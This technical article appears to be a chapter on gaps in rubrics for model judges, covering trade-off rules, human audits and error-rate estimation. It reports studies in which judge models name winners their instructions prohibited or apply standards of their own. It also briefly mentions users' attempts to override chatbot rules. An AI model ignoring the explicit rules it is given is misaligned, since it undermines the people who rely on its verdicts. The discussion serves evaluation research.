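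When a rubric lacks a criterion or a rule for trade-offs, a model judge may apply its own standard. This can catch an error the rubric omits, but it can also produce a confident verdict on a question that nobody has decided.

### A rubric with a missing criterion

Suppose a prompt asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric gives 10 points for a professional tone and 5 for correct grammar and spelling. A polite 40-word email with no subject line can get full marks. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) give this rubric as an example in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, which presents RIFT, a taxonomy of nine ways a rubric can fail. The paper defines "missing criteria" as a failure where the prompt implies at least one essential requirement that a grader could check but no criterion covers. A criterion that mentions the requirement only vaguely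 is a different failure.

The definition compares the rubric with the prompt, so it can't reveal a requirement that is absent from both. For example, the shop's returns policy might say that customers must enclose the receipt. If the prompt only asks for a polite reply to a customer and the rubric doesn't mention the receipt, comparing the two won't expose the omission.

Aich and colleagues also tested whether measurements of a rubric can show how it has failed. They damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight ways, such as deleting half the criteria. They calculated 17 measures, including the number of criteria and how essential each criterion seemed to a panel of experts simulated by GPT-5.5. A simple classifier used the changes in these measures to identify the type of damage, and was correct 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault directly, was correct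 56.7% of the time. It also reported a fault in 82% of the undamaged rubrics.

The comparison favours the classifier, which had the measures for each rubric before and after the damage, while Claude saw only one version. In those measures, deleted criteria showed up mainly as a lower number of criteria. Someone with a new rubric has no complete version to compare it with, and the rubric may be short because the task is simple. All the authors work at Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers.

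### Criteria that a model wrote but did not choose

A rubric can also lack a criterion that a model generated but the system didn't select. In the due diligence study by Karkehabadi and colleagues, pools of 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. The 60 candidates that the system selected from each pool covered only 34.9%.

The system ranked each candidate by its average similarity to the five candidates most like it, which favours requirements that the model generated repeatedly. A requirement that appears in six wordings can take up six of the 60 places, while an important one that the model generated only once ranks near the bottom.

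To see how good a selection could be, the researchers also used the expert rubric to choose candidates, each time taking the one that covered the most remaining expert criteria. Thirty candidates chosen this way covered 81.6% of the expert criteria, and 60 covered every expert criterion that the pool could cover. When candidates were ranked without the expert rubric, even the top 200 covered only 72.2%. The pool therefore contained a short, fairly complete rubric, but the ranking did not place its criteria at the top. Two methods that used a model to select candidates did worse than keeping the entire pool because they removed useful criteria.

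The 34.9% reflects this ranking more than how well models write rubrics. Given a single request, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a list covering 78.2% of the expert criteria, averaged over three kinds of task. The paper doesn't give the list's length, so comparing it with a rubric of 60 isn't fair, but the result makes it less likely that the low figure is a limit on what models can do.

The pool covered more than the single request because the system searched the documents in several ways. One search went through the contracts clause by clause, and another followed each person or company from document to document. Adding a new kind of search raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more candidates with the existing searches added at most 1.5. In an example from the paper, a narrative reports seven retention awards worth $1.85 million, but the accompanying schedule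 lists six worth $1.775 million. A useful criterion would require the report to point out this difference, but someone who had read only one of the documents would have no reason to write it.

A large pool of candidate criteria may still help a human reviewer, who would otherwise have to think of each missing criterion. An expert who reads 400 candidates only has to recognise the ones that matter, although that is a lot of reading for each task.

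### What missing criteria do to the verdict

A rubric's coverage matters only if it changes the judge's verdict. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *RubricBench*, using 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. Annotators wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions for each pair, using only the instruction. Judges then picked the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the annotators' rubric. The table shows how often four of the judges agreed with the human choice, where guessing would give 50%.

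| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

In one pair, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the missing rate. The model-written rubric lacks this criterion and checks the arithmetic instead, which reverses the verdict. It fails a response that asks for the rate, because that response contains no result, and passes one that assumes 3% and calculates from there.

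Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched nothing in the human rubric. The paper calls these hallucinations, which is too harsh, since the annotators might not have thought of every sensible criterion. But the extra criteria didn't make up for the missing ones. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% when more rubrics were sampled, while it reached 75.4% with two human criteria chosen at random and 85.3% with eight.

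The gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs, which lowers the scores of unaided judges. In many of these pairs, the worse response was longer or better formatted, and in others, model judges had reasoned badly.

Even with the human rubric, the judges in the table were wrong 15% to 18% of the time. Some of these errors came from how the judges combined the criteria. In one case, two responses about drinking water both met every criterion, and the rubric had no rule for breaking ties. The judge picked the one that "aligns more with healthy hydration practices", a standard the rubric didn't include.

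### Two responses and no rule for choosing

A tie is the simplest case. The problem is more serious when each response is better on some of the criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question "How can I get to campus?" Response A suggests walking or taking the bus, noting that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Response B makes a single short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria, and the last two columns show two ways of weighting them.

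| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

With the first weighting, A scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and B scores 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. With the second, B wins by 0.70 to 0.30. The rubric allows both weightings, so it doesn't determine a winner. More accurate scoring wouldn't help, because the criterion scores are already exact.

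A problem arises when an evaluator has to compare two outputs or add up points, and nobody has specified how much each criterion counts. This isn't a specification gap in the sense used so far, because no requirement is missing. Test suites avoid the problem because a patch has to pass every test.

Pan and colleagues say that a rubric supports a winner only if every permitted weighting favours the same response. Let *x*ⱼ be +1 if A alone meets criterion *j*, −1 if B alone does, and 0 if they are equal, and let *W* be the set of permitted weightings. Then A is the supported winner if

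min over *w* in *W* of (*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ) > 0.

B is the supported winner if the maximum of the sum is below zero. In the travel example, the sum ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so neither response is a supported winner. If every criterion has a positive weight but the weights are unspecified, a response is sure to win only when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A judge that names a winner in any other case needs another premise, such as "brevity matters most". The paper calls this "silent value completion" when the judge doesn't state the premise.

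### Judges that choose anyway

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges respect this limit. In its main experiment, the judge receives only the exact result for each of five criteria, with no text to evaluate. For example, the results might be that only response A is complete, only response B is concise, and the two are equal on the other three criteria. The instructions explicitly prohibit weights, priorities and majority voting, and require the judge to answer "underdetermined" whenever each response wins on at least one criterion.

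Six open-weight models, run without reasoning, correctly handled all the pairs in which one response was clearly better or the two were equal. But on the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, which broke the rule they had been given. The figures therefore measure how often the models failed to follow a rule, and don't show what happens when a rubric doesn't cover the case.

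The judges compared each pair of responses in both orders. In 577 cases, a judge chose the same response both times, and it was always the one that had won more criteria. These judges were using the majority rule that their instructions prohibited. Other choices depended on the order. GLM-4-9B, the worst of the six, chose the response in the same position both times for 766 of the 1,345 pairs.

Reasoning almost eliminated these violations. Three models with reasoning turned on were tested on every possible combination of results and named an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments. They also got all the clear cases right, so they didn't avoid violations simply by never picking a winner.

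But reasoning can't supply a rule that the rubric lacks. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, read the actual responses for 200 pairs with a verified conflict, each in both orders. When its instructions included the rule, it named no winner in any of the 400 presentations. When they included nothing about trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 (44%), and in 119 of those it stated no premise for its choice. In all 176, its own scores showed the conflict, so it had enough information to report that the rubric didn't determine a winner. The two sets of instructions also specified different reply formats, which may account for some of the difference.

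Even an explicit rule for trade-offs doesn't fully determine the verdict, because the judge also has to score the criteria. In 23 pairs from MultiPref, a collection of human ratings, all four raters agreed on how the responses compared in helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and these criteria favored different responses. GPT-6.1 Sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. Each time, it correctly applied the rule to its own scores, which showed no conflict.

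Raters also disagree about how to score each criterion. The rule contradicted a rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when Pan and colleagues applied it to that rater's own criterion scores, but in 28.8% when they used the average scores of the other three raters. So a judge could follow a complete rubric perfectly and still often disagree with the person it is meant to represent.

### Stating how much each criterion counts

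The trade-off rule can give a range for each weight instead of an exact value. In another dataset, HUMAINE, people compared conversations on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues tried a rule that lets each criterion weigh between 0.20 and 0.40. If three criteria favour A and one favours B, the lone criterion weighs at most 0.40, so the other three weigh at least 0.60 and A wins. If two favour A, one favours B and the fourth is tied, both sides can weigh 0.40, so the rule leaves the pair undecided.

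This settled 756 more of the 30,425 comparisons than a rule that requires the winner not to lose on any criterion. The additional decisions were less reliable. When the person had a clear preference, these decisions contradicted their overall choice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 0.9% for decisions that needed no trade-off. That may be acceptable, and whoever declares the range can at least see which verdicts depend on it.

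Exact weights can also be wrong. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with their GPT-5.5-simulated panel's view of which criteria were essential. In 10 of them, the more essential criteria tended to carry less weight. This is a reason to check the weights, but it doesn't prove that the experts were wrong, because the panel was simulated and a weak negative correlation can arise by chance in a rubric with few criteria.

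In an average rubric, a response could fail the essential criterion with the lowest weight and still keep 95% of the points. The same arithmetic hid a missing allergy in the coverage score of a clinical note. If failing one criterion should be enough to reject the output, the rubric has to include that rule, because adding up points won't enforce it.

### Obeying the rubric and seeing past it

A judge that fills a gap in its rubric departs from it, and this usually counts as a mistake in tests of judges. One such test is RuVerBench, which Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Each of its 2,458 cases pairs one criterion with either a research report or the full log of a coding agent's work. Two groups of annotators independently decided whether the output met the criterion, and the researchers settled disagreements.

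The best judges did about as well as the annotators. On the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and the annotators averaged 94.5% when measured against the final labels. On the coding logs, GPT-5.4 had 89.4% and the annotators averaged 90.5%.

Peng and colleagues found two main patterns in the errors of leading models, though they don't report how common each one was. Some judges accepted an output that met only part of the criterion. For example, Qwen3.5-27B was given a criterion that required a table row to include the study's title and a particular statistical test, and it passed a row that had neither because the row contained other relevant information. Other judges added requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described a filter for copied code because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary precaution.

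The annotators were instructed not to add any requirement that the criterion didn't state, so if a judge adds one and it changes the verdict, that counts as an error, however sensible the requirement is. This is reasonable in a test of whether judges can apply a criterion, but it penalises judges for doing what they would need to do to catch an error the rubric omits.

The refund email with the wrong period meets every written criterion, so a test of how well a judge follows its rubric requires the judge to pass it, but the shop needs the judge to reject it. Choosing a judge by its score on a test like RuVerBench may therefore mean choosing one that is less likely to object to the incorrect 14-day period.

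Adding requirements doesn't always help; the objection to the answer about copied code was only about wording. A judge's own standards can also hide an error. In one coding task, a criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that wrote in English, reasoning that the user had written in English. Matching the user's language would be polite in most conversations, but here it violated an explicit requirement.

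RubricBench also gives some support for having judges follow the rubric they are given, at least on these difficult pairs. Without a rubric, the judges in the table could apply any standard, but they did little better than chance, or worse, until they received the human criteria.

One solution is to ask the judge first whether the output meets each written criterion, and then, separately, what other problems it notices. The developer can check the first answer against the written criteria and the second against what the task requires, and an extra objection no longer has to count as a failure to follow instructions. The AI code reviewers in the Django study did something similar when they accepted a patch but described its defect in their feedback.

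It is probably better to ask the two questions in separate calls. Peng and colleagues found that judging several criteria at once made little consistent difference for the research reports. On the coding logs, however, every model they tested became less accurate with four or five criteria per call, often by more than 10 percentage points. Adding criteria to fill gaps in a rubric may therefore make the judge worse at applying the existing ones, unless it checks each criterion separately.

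### Verdicts that follow the rubric's wording

A judge can also depart from its rubric without detecting anything new. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, assess responses to medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by clinicians. They trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria, without the questions or responses. The classifier scored above chance (0.5), and in some cases above 0.8, even after the researchers corrected for one verdict being more common than the other. The same was true of rubrics for research reports.

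This doesn't by itself show that the judge was at fault, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Nearly every response to a medical question will recommend seeing a doctor, and few will give the exact dose of a second-line drug, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria alone.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which the correct verdict was supposed to change. In the first, the model Mistral-7B wrote one response that met a criterion and another that violated it. The judge gave opposite verdicts in the expected direction for only 37.7% of the 493 pairs. In the second, the response stayed the same and Mistral-7B reversed the meaning of the criterion. The judge changed its verdict for 16.8% of responses by one model and 32.2% of those by another.

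The experiment with reversed criteria is the weaker of the two. If a criterion requires a response to recommend a drug and the reversed criterion requires it to advise against the drug, a response that never mentions the drug fails both, so the judge is right to give the same verdict. A small model wrote the material, and some pairs were probably faulty even though the researchers checked it by hand. The judge was also a small model, and the much better results in RuVerBench suggest that current models follow their criteria more closely.

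Still, the result matters for the inheritance argument, because a judge that departs from its criteria doesn't necessarily detect more errors. Bagaria and colleagues' judge often gave the same verdict whether or not the response met the criterion. A judge that doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones on a requirement in its rubric is unlikely to do so on a requirement the rubric omits.

None of these experiments directly measures how often a judge catches an error when the rubric lacks the criterion for it. The RubricBench test with two human criteria comes closest. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 75.4% of the time with most of the rubric removed, but the remaining criteria may have been enough to decide many of those pairs. A direct test would remove only the criterion that an output violates and check whether the judge still identifies the error.

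## Collecting human labels that can expose a gap

A real gap in a specification is a missing criterion that nobody has noticed, so removing a known criterion can't test for it. To find one, people have to read a sample of outputs and compare their own verdicts with the evaluator's. The comparison works only if they don't take their standard from the evaluator's specification.

### Labelling against the task

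Suppose the manager gives the online shop's staff the checker's three tests as instructions for labeling the first collection of 200 emails. They reject the 10 emails without an order number and the 8 that never use the word "refund", and they pass the 30 with the wrong refund period. Their labels match the checker's verdicts on all 200 emails, although the checker catches only 10 of the 40 faulty ones.

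Researchers often validate model judges by comparing their labels with human labels on the same rubric items. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators agreed with the judge 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (88.9%). In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), human labels matched those of a judge used in training on 89.3% of 664 rubric items. These figures show how often the judge applies a criterion as people would, but they can't reveal a criterion that the rubric lacks. Peng and colleagues told their annotators to report an ambiguous criterion instead of guessing what it meant, but that instruction only covers criteria already in the rubric.

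The labellers should instead work from what a competent employee would have, the customer's message, the returns policy and the draft email. They decide whether the email could go out and, if not, write down why. They should not see the three tests or the checker's verdict until they have finished. Giving them the policy matters as much as hiding the tests and verdict, because a labeller without it will accept "14 days" as readily as the checker does.

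The written reasons matter because a bare rejection doesn't show what went wrong. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which two of its authors graded 84 summaries of medical calls as good or bad. Automatic checks for length, required fields and personal information caught only a third of the 27 bad ones. The grades alone don't show whether the other two thirds had faults outside those criteria or whether the checks applied the criteria badly.

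### The steps of an audit

An audit that can expose a gap has six steps:

1. Draw one random sample from the outputs that the evaluator passed and another from those it flagged. Record how many outputs each sample came from, since the two groups usually differ in size.
2. Have people label the outputs against the task, with reasons, before they see the specification or the verdicts.
3. Sort the reasons for rejection into groups, such as "wrong refund period".
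4. For each group, look for a criterion that would have rejected those outputs if the evaluator had applied it correctly. If there is none, mark the group as a gap. If there is one, the evaluator either lacked information or made an error of judgement.
5. Revise the specification, supply the missing information or repair the check.
6. Label a fresh sample and test the revised evaluator on it.

In the shop's case, an existing test covers the 10 emails without an order number, but no test covers the 30 with the wrong refund period. The staff also accept the 8 emails that the checker rejected for lacking the word "refund". The audit shows that the checker lacks one criterion and applies another that the task doesn't require.

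How broad the groups are affects the repair. If the staff put wrong refund periods and wrong return addresses into separate groups, they will probably write two new tests. If they put both under "contradicts the returns policy", they are more likely to give the policy to a model judge. Starting with narrow groups is sensible because merging them later is easier than rereading the emails to split broad ones.

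*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, argues that scoring requires both finding criteria in the outputs and combining them into rules that account for every output, including those where two criteria conflict.

### Standards that change during grading

People may not know their own standard until they have read some outputs. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but their criteria change as they grade.

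They observed it in nine developers who had built products with language models. The developers used a tool called EvalGen to write checks for a system that extracted well-known names from tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, has the user grade outputs with a thumbs up or down, and selects the checks that best match those grades.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output. One of the two who had graded outputs before choosing any criteria said grading first had revealed rules missing from the prompt. Another, who had started with the criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

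Participants also changed what existing criteria meant. Two required the extracted names to be proper nouns and at first rejected any output with even one exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most names were proper nouns. The grades don't show whether this was a sensible correction to a rule that was too strict or whether the participants had grown used to the model's mistakes. A team in this position should ask what the extracted names are for, since a standard that adapts to the model's usual performance can hide an error.

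Labellers' standards drift as they grade, which makes early labels unreliable. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. A better policy is to finish a first pass, settle the standard, and then regrade the whole sample. Labellers should still be able to reject an output for a reason the settled standard doesn't mention, because otherwise the standard will become another rubric with its own gaps.

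The study was small, with one main task and at most 40 minutes with the tool per participant. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have ended the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, but they did not test this.

Raters' standards can also change between audits. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate research ideas in two waves, repeating some ideas in both. Changes in the ratings of the repeated ideas showed how far each person's standard had moved, and the researchers subtracted that change from the person's other ratings. The shop could likewise mix a few old emails into each new batch. If the staff now reject emails they accepted in the spring, a higher error rate may reflect stricter staff rather than worse emails.

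### Reading what the evaluator passed

A recall probe estimates how many errors an evaluator misses ("recall" is another name for sensitivity). Someone labels a sample of outputs that the evaluator passed and counts the faulty ones. Checking only flagged outputs is easier, because there are fewer of them and a larger share are faulty, but it shows only what share of the flags are correct.

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran a small probe of this kind. They studied hostility and pressure that users direct at chatbots, so the items were users' messages, not model outputs. One detector matched word patterns in eight categories, such as insults and threats. The other was OpenAI's moderation system, whose verdicts came with the dataset. At least one of them flagged about 5% of the 1.5 million messages. One author then read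 29 messages that neither had flagged and found mistreatment in 4 (13.8%).

Out of every 1,000 messages, the detectors flag about 50 and pass 950. If 4 in 29 (13.8%) of the 950 contain mistreatment, the detectors miss about 131 cases. Even if all 50 flags were correct, the detectors would catch only 50 of 181 cases, or 28%.

The probe is too small to support that figure as an estimate. The paper gives an interval of 5.5% to 30.6% for the share of unflagged messages with mistreatment, and the real uncertainty is greater because all 29 messages came from one part of the dataset. But even at 5.5%, the detectors would miss about as many cases as they flag. The four missed cases involved soliciting content, or pressure and coercion through role-play, so a definition limited to insults and threats might have counted none of them.

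The author also labelled the 29 messages with the same rubrics used for flagged ones. The probe could therefore find mistreatment that the detectors missed, but not kinds of mistreatment that the rubrics left out.

Another check in the same study shows why the sample should be random. A model judge had labelled the flagged messages, and the author relabelled some of them to validate it. The author took the first rows of a file sorted by category, so the check covered only profanity, one of eight categories. Attempts to override the model's rules turned out to be the most common category after correction for false alarms, but no human had checked the judge's labels for them.

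### Planted and natural errors

A natural error is one the system made without anyone asking it to. Natural errors can reveal problems nobody had thought of, but people have to read many outputs to find rare ones. If 1 in 500 of the emails that pass gives the wrong return address, someone who reads 200 passing emails has about a two in three chance of finding no such error.

Planting errors takes much less work. The shop could put a wrong address into 100 good emails and count how many the evaluator catches. But someone has to think of a wrong address as a possible error first. Changes made without a particular gap in mind, like the one that exposed the untested `urlize()` function, partly avoid this problem, but they can only expose missing checks on things the original output already did.

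In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) planted an unusually wide range of errors in GPT-4-Turbo's answers to questions from public test sets. They had the model alter its own answers in prescribed ways, such as changing a number, removing an important fact or using the wrong formula. Students reviewed every planted error. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 contain one of 22 kinds of error and 516 contain a harmless change, such as a paraphrase.

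On average, the judges missed more than half of the errors. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo changed its score when it judged the original and altered answers separately, with and without a rubric. In both cases it had to explain its score.

| Type of change | Plain prompt | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Error in long-form writing | 43% | 15% |
| Factual error | 46% | 27% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 43% | 20% |
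| Error in reasoning | 75% | 67% |
| Harmless change | 29% | 4% |

Doddapaneni and colleagues describe the plain prompt as better at detecting errors, but it also made the judge much more likely to change its score after a harmless edit. Subtracting the rate for harmless edits from the rate for planted errors puts the rubric ahead on facts (23 percentage points to 17), instructions (16 to 14) and reasoning (63 to 46), and behind only on long-form writing (11 to 14). A test with planted errors alone would have favoured the more erratic judge, so such tests need to include harmless edits too.

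The judges in that study are now old, and the paper acknowledges that its list of 22 kinds of error is not exhaustive. A newer study, Selvam and Ghosh (2026), *Eval-Pair Matrix*, plants fewer kinds of error but produces more natural answers. A model altered the source passages rather than the answers. For example, the original passages reported that attendance at WNBA women's basketball games had risen by 48%, and the altered ones gave 35%. Three models then answered questions from the altered passages, and the same three judged every answer against the originals. An answer with the 35% figure contains a planted error, but the model wrote it in its own words while trying to answer correctly.

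The main analysis covers 275 questions whose alterations passed a series of validity checks. The judges flagged 83% of the answers that repeated the false claim, but only 67% of the answers that gave both the true and the false version. The study mainly tested whether models are lenient towards their own errors, and found almost no difference in how often they caught them.

The 83% looks far better than the 2024 results, but the improvement may owe as much to these judges having the original passages as to the newer models. In the older study, GPT-4-Turbo did much better when it had a correct answer for comparison, giving full marks to only 11% of the answers with factual errors. Performance on planted errors also may not carry over to natural ones, as Fox and colleagues found with their thresholds for clinical notes.

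Natural and planted errors work well together. If the shop's staff find one email with the wrong return address, they can plant that error in 100 more and see whether the evaluator usually misses it. They still need natural errors to learn how often the system gets the address wrong.

### When the label is at fault

An evaluator's flag can look like a false alarm because the label covers too few kinds of error. Selvam and Ghosh had a model label only whether each answer repeated the planted claim, whereas the judges checked the answers against the original passages for any factual error. By those labels, the judges raised 209 false alarms. A human reviewer examined 25 of them and found that 22 pointed to some other real error, two were due to mistakes in the label, and one was unclear.

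In one case, the question was how changes at the SEC, the American securities regulator, had affected lease reporting. The answer avoided the planted claim but credited the SEC with the effects of an accounting standard that, according to the source, came from a different body, so the judge was right to object.

This result is a good reason to read apparent false alarms before counting them, but it doesn't show that the judges rarely raise false alarms. The 25 cases were not a random sample, and there was only one reviewer, who knew the judge's decision in each case because the task was to assess it. The reviewer also applied a strict standard for what the passages supported.

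However, rechecking only the disputed cases creates a bias. Suppose a judge and the staff agree on 170 of 200 emails. The staff recheck the other 30 and decide the judge was right about 12 of them, so agreement rises from 85% to 91%. Now suppose both were wrong about 10 of the 170 emails on which they agreed. The judge is actually right about 160 + 12 = 172 emails, or 86%, which is closer to the original 85% than to the corrected 91%.

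Corrections to disputed labels can only raise the judge's score, because each one changes a disagreement into an agreement. Errors that the judge shares with the staff stay hidden, and a specification gap is especially likely to produce them when the staff have absorbed the evaluator's standard. The staff should therefore also recheck a random sample of the agreed cases, without knowing which cases are in dispute. Selvam and Ghosh's reviewer checked some agreed cases and confirmed all 31 in which the judge had passed an answer without the planted claim and 21 of the 23 in which it had flagged an answer with the claim.

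Peng and colleagues also rechecked only disagreements, but these were between two groups of people who had not seen a judge's verdict. This leaves any mistakes the groups share uncorrected, but it doesn't favour the judge.

Experts may disagree without either having made a mistake. Two members of staff may disagree about whether an email needs an apology because the shop has never decided, and a majority vote would hide that. Their written reasons help to distinguish such cases from slips, such as misreading a date. People can also agree on a score for different reasons, as the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) sometimes did. Those evaluators also tended to rate dense answers with many references higher, whether or not the references were credible, so an expert's approval is weaker evidence when the expert has not checked the facts.

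Including some outputs that the organisation has already accepted, as METR did with merged human patches, helps distinguish strict labelling from poor performance by the system. Some requirements are better checked by code than by human labellers. Several developers in the EvalGen study didn't trust their own grades on criteria such as word count, which code can check exactly.

### Revising the specification and testing it again

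Some requirements missing from the evaluator's specification are also missing from the instructions to the model that writes the outputs. The hamel.dev article *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025) says that many teams discover preferences they had never stated, and advises them to fix the prompt before building an evaluator. Telling the email writer about the 30-day period might remove most of the errors. For errors that persist, the article recommends simple code checks where possible, because a model judge needs at least 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance.

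Because human labels are expensive, several researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used disagreement among five model judges to find unclear parts of a rubric. They split each rubric into smaller criteria and had a model rewrite the ones the judges disagreed on most. On news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to about 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The gain depended on choosing the disputed criteria, since rewriting an equal number of others had little effect.

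But the judges did not agree more with the human experts. Their correlation with the expert ratings changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria the researchers had set in advance. The method also could not have filled a specification gap, because judges can't disagree about a criterion the specification omits, and the rewriting instructions prohibited adding new concepts.

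*RubricCraft* (2026) looks for new criteria in differences between several attempts at the same task. If one draft email gives a refund period of 14 days and another gives 30, the difference suggests the rubric should cover refund periods. As with Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, there is no difference to notice if every draft gives 14 days, and somebody still has to decide which differences matter.

The final test needs fresh outputs because the checker was revised in response to the old ones. Suppose the shop adds a test for the phrase "30 days". The checker will now catch all 30 of the emails that gave the wrong period. But a new batch might include emails that promise a refund within "30 days of placing your order", although the policy counts from delivery. These emails pass all four tests, and staff can notice the error only if they work from the policy rather than the list of tests.

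*LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for model judges, asks developers to state what their criteria miss, whether they changed the criteria after tuning the judge, and when they decided to stop. It is reasonable to stop for now when a fresh sample shows no new kind of failure. The shop should also report the size of that sample, since 200 emails would probably not contain an error that affects 1 in 500.

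## Estimating the true error rate from a judge and a labelled sample

Suppose the online shop now uses a model judge, which flags 100 of 1,000 draft emails, an apparent error rate of 10%. The staff label all 100 flagged emails and a random 200 of the 900 that the judge passed. They work from the returns policy, with the flagged and passed emails mixed together and the verdicts hidden. They find that 70 of the flagged emails are faulty, as are 18 of the 200 passed emails they sampled.

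### From 10% to 15.1%

The 18 faulty emails are 9% of the passed emails in the sample. If the same share holds for all 900, the judge missed about 81 errors. The table shows the estimated counts.

| | Faulty | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Passed | 81 | 819 | 900 |
| Total | 151 | 849 | 1,000 |

The estimated error rate is therefore 15.1%. The judge's sensitivity is 70/151, or 46%, and its specificity is 819/849, or 96.5%.

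The staff read every flagged email but fewer than a quarter of the others, so each labelled pass stands for 4.5 emails and has to count 4.5 times. Pooling the 300 labels without this weighting would give an error rate of 88/300, or 29%, and a sensitivity of 70/88, or 80%, both of which are too high.

The same weighting can estimate how often the judge catches each kind of error, using the reasons the staff wrote down. Suppose 2 of the 70 faulty flagged emails and 14 of the 18 faulty passed ones give the wrong refund period. After weighting, the 14 represent about 63 emails, so there are about 65 such errors, of which the judge caught 3%. It caught 68 of about 86 other errors, or 79%. This difference, which the overall rate of 46% hides, points to a possible gap in the specification.

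### Why 88.9% agreement says so little

The judge and the staff agree on an estimated 70 + 819 = 889 of the 1,000 emails, or 88.9%, even though the judge misses over half the errors. Agreement is high because most emails are acceptable. A judge that passed every email would agree with the staff on 84.9%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If the judge flagged 10% of emails at random and the staff rejected 15.1%, both would reject 0.10 × 0.151 = 1.5% and both would accept 0.90 × 0.849 = 76.4%. They would agree on 77.9% in total. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the judge covers:

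κ = (0.889 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779) ≈ 0.50.

Kappa is more informative than raw agreement, but it still combines two kinds of error into one number. A judge with the reverse of the shop's error counts, 30 missed errors and 81 false alarms, would also agree with the staff on 88.9% of emails. Its sensitivity would be 80% and its kappa 0.62. A shop that mainly fears missed errors would much prefer that judge, and it needs both judges' sensitivity and specificity to see why.

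### How far off the estimate could be

Another random 200 passes might have contained 12 faulty emails, or 25. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true share, calculated by a method that captures it in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval is a good choice when errors are rare. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the sample size and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

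For *p* = 0.09 and *n* = 200, this gives 5.8% to 13.8%, or roughly 52 to 124 missed errors among the 900 passes. The staff read every flagged email, so the 70 errors they found there add no sampling uncertainty. The error rate is then between 12.2% and 19.4%, and the judge's sensitivity is between 36% and 57%, so it is a little uncertain whether the judge misses over half the errors. The interval is slightly too wide because the formula ignores that the staff have already read 200 of the 900 passes.

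All of this depends on the staff having picked the 200 emails at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what a sample makes likely from what the labels alone establish. The staff know of 88 faulty emails and have not read 700, so the labels alone prove only that the error rate is between 8.8% and 78.8%. If the staff had picked the 200 shortest emails instead, they could not narrow that range without further assumptions.

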